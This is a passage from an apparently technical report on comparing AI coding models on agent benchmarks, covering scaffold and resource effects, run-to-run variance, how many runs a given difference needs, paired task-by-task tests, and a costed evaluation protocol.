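| Sage and the five main competitors, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Nothing the report mentions | A ranking in Claude Code with 12 times the usual time |
| Sage and GPT-6 Astra, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Time limits, and possibly the scaffold | No ranking |
| Sage and Claude Opus 5, SWE-Bench Pro | Nothing the report mentions | A ranking in Claude Code |
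| Sage and GPT-5.6 Sol, SWE-Bench Pro | Scaffold | A ranking of two systems |
| Laguna M.1 and Laguna XS.2, all four agent benchmarks | Nothing the report mentions | A ranking in Poolside's scaffold |
| Laguna M.1 and competitors, all four agent benchmarks | Scaffold, resources, repairs, number of runs | At most a rough placing |

Laguna M.1's results show how to read the last row. It scored 45.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, 4.8 points more than GLM-4.7. In Anthropic's experiment, changing only the resources moved a score by 6 points, so Laguna's larger machine could account for this entire lead. But DeepSeek-V4 Flash scored 11.1 points more than Laguna M.1, and a shortage of memory or processors cannot explain Laguna's deficit. The comparison with DeepSeek is therefore more informative, although the scaffolds still differ.

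### How many runs a small difference needs

Most published agent scores come from one pass over the benchmark. An early check probably understated how much such scores vary between runs. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports a standard deviation of only 0.49 percentage points across six runs of its agent on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. The agent solved 17.94% of tasks on average in one attempt and 23.89% in at least one of two. An agent that inconsistent should have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the six runs were probably unusually close together by chance.

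In the 60,000 attempts that Bjarnason and colleagues collected, the best and worst of ten runs with the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Setting the temperature to 0 did not help, and three of the six agents had standard deviations of 1.6 to 1.8 points at that setting. In one task, two runs at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the second succeeded.

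Suppose two models each have a run-to-run standard deviation of σ, and a team runs each of them n times. The difference between their averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For a difference of d points, the required number of runs per model is

n = 2(zσ/d)²

rounded up. With z = 1.96, an observed difference of d just reaches the usual 5% significance threshold. With z = 2.80, a team has an 80% chance of reaching that threshold if the true difference is d. This chance is called statistical power. The table uses σ = 1.5.

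| Difference in points | Runs per model to reach the threshold | Runs per model for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 36 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 |

Five runs per model are too few to reliably detect a 2-point difference. If the true difference is 2 points, the observed difference will be smaller about half the time, and the chance of missing it is roughly 44%. With one run per model, the chance is about 85%. The formula also assumes σ is known, so a team that estimates it from the same runs needs about ten runs instead of nine.

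These numbers apply to one fixed set of 500 tasks. On a smaller benchmark, each task has more weight, so scores vary more. With the same mixture of tasks, scores on an 89-task benchmark would have a standard deviation of about 3.6 points across runs, and detecting a 2-point difference would take about 50 runs per model. Either benchmark would require roughly 4,500 attempts per model in total. The result would still describe only the tasks tested, and generalizing beyond them must also account for the standard error from the choice of tasks.

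A team can estimate σ, the standard deviation of a single run's score, from two runs of the same model. If a share f of the N tasks pass in one run and fail in the other, σ is about √(f/2N). For example, if 20% of 500 tasks change, σ is about √(0.2/1000), or 1.4 points. The estimate assumes that tasks vary independently, so it will be too low if a server fault spoils many attempts at once.

A statistically significant result from single runs can still mislead. When Liu and Han first ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on their 445 tasks, its scores with three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a significant difference even after correction for multiple tests. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

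### Comparing the models task by task

Two models usually find many of the same tasks easy and many of the same tasks hard. A paired comparison uses this by looking at the difference on each task. Suppose model A solves 300 of 500 tasks and model B solves 320:

| | B solves the task | B fails the task |
|---|---|---|
| A solves the task | 280 | 20 |
| A fails the task | 40 | 160 |

If a team treats the two scores as unrelated, the 4-point difference has a standard error of 3.1 points and could easily be due to chance. But the models agree on 440 tasks, which therefore don't contribute to the difference. McNemar's test uses only the other 60, of which B wins 40 and A wins 20. If the models were equally good, each of these tasks would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.4% of the time. Pairing the results by task also reduces the standard error to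 1.5 points, about half the unpaired figure, without any additional runs.

With several runs, the team averages each model's results on each task and subtracts one average from the other. To get an interval, it can use the bootstrap, which redraws the tasks at random many times and recomputes the mean difference each time. Liu and Han used both methods, which need the verdict for every task and not just a published percentage. If an infrastructure error removes one model's attempt, the team must repeat that attempt or drop the task for both models.

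Even with pairing, a very small benchmark has little statistical power. On the 45 hard tasks, two runs disagreed on about six. Even if the same run had solved all six, the difference would be only just significant (p = 0.03).

Pairing and repetition do not remove a systematic difference in setup. An observed difference between two models is the sum of the difference between the models, the effect of their setups, and chance. More runs reduce only the contribution of chance. Ten runs of Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym give its average score to within about 0.5 points, but that average is 28.6 points lower than in nano-agent. Only a change of setup can reveal such an effect, as with an engine's repetition penalty.

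### A protocol for comparing two coding models

The following protocol uses one shared scaffold for the main result, then tests whether the result holds in each developer's own scaffold. In the example, a team wants to detect a 2-point difference on a benchmark of 500 repository tasks. The team should choose the settings, number of runs and statistical test before seeing any scores.

| Variable | What to fix | What to record | How to test sensitivity |
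|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks and grader | One benchmark version, its official tests and container images | Version, task list, every patch and verdict | Regrade the saved patches without known defective tasks |
| Access to solutions | The same network rules, with later project history removed | Every outside request | Count attempts that retrieved a fix as failures and recompute |
| Prompt | The same task text, inside each model's own template | The exact tokens of several prompts | Reword the instructions on a sample of tasks |
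| Decoding and reasoning | Each developer's recommended temperature, and an effort level chosen in advance | All settings, including defaults | Try another effort level on a sample |
| Output and context | One generous limit, and one rule for a full context window | Token counts and the reason each response ended | Repeat a sample with twice the limit |
| Engine or provider | One engine version, number format and GPU type, or one named provider per model | Versions, dates, failed requests | Use a second engine or provider on a sample, and repeat some tasks at the end |
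| Scaffold | One minimal scaffold at a fixed version | Version, tool errors, full records | Run both models in both developers' scaffolds |
| Memory, processors and time | The same generous limits | Peak memory, killed processes, duration | Count only successes within a shorter time, and rerun a sample with more memory |
| Chance | The same number of runs for each model | The verdict for every task and run | Compare the difference between models with the difference between reruns |

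The scaffold test should run both models in both developers' scaffolds. If each model runs only in its own developer's scaffold, the team can see which system did better but not whether the model or the scaffold made the difference. Testing all four combinations shows whether one model leads in both scaffolds or only in its own developer's. If the same model leads in both, the team has good grounds for a general claim about the two models on these tasks. If the order changes, the team should report the result for each combination rather than an average.

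Many teams can't afford this, so the next table gives a smaller version. The low end of the cost range assumes about $0.40 per attempt, which Liu and Han measured for Claude Opus 5.5 on their hard tasks. The high end assumes $1.84, the average for the original HAL runs.

| | Full version | Small budget |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | All 500 | 200 chosen at random |
| Main comparison | Nine runs per model in the minimal scaffold | One run per model in the minimal scaffold |
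| Check on chance | Included in the nine runs | One rerun of one model |
| Developers' scaffolds | Three runs per model in each | 40 tasks per model, in its own developer's scaffold |
| Attempts | 15,000 | 680 |
| Approximate cost | $6,000 to $27,600 | $270 to $1,250 |
| Difference it can detect with 80% power | 2 points | About 9 points |

Most of the small version's budget goes to running different tasks, because repeating a few reveals little about the rest. The 40 tasks in each developer's scaffold are meant to expose gross faults, such as responses cut off at a limit or tool calls in the wrong format, and are too few to measure a small effect. Someone should read the records as well as count the passes. If the two models finish less than 9 points apart, the team will often have to report that it found no clear difference.

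Published records can reduce the cost further. Dan and colleagues are releasing all 5,778 attempts from their scaffold experiment. A team could run a new model in one of the same scaffolds, with the same version, limits and grading rules, and compare its results task by task with those of GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 or Inkling without paying to run those models again. The team should first rerun a few dozen of the published attempts, because the provider or the containers may have changed since.
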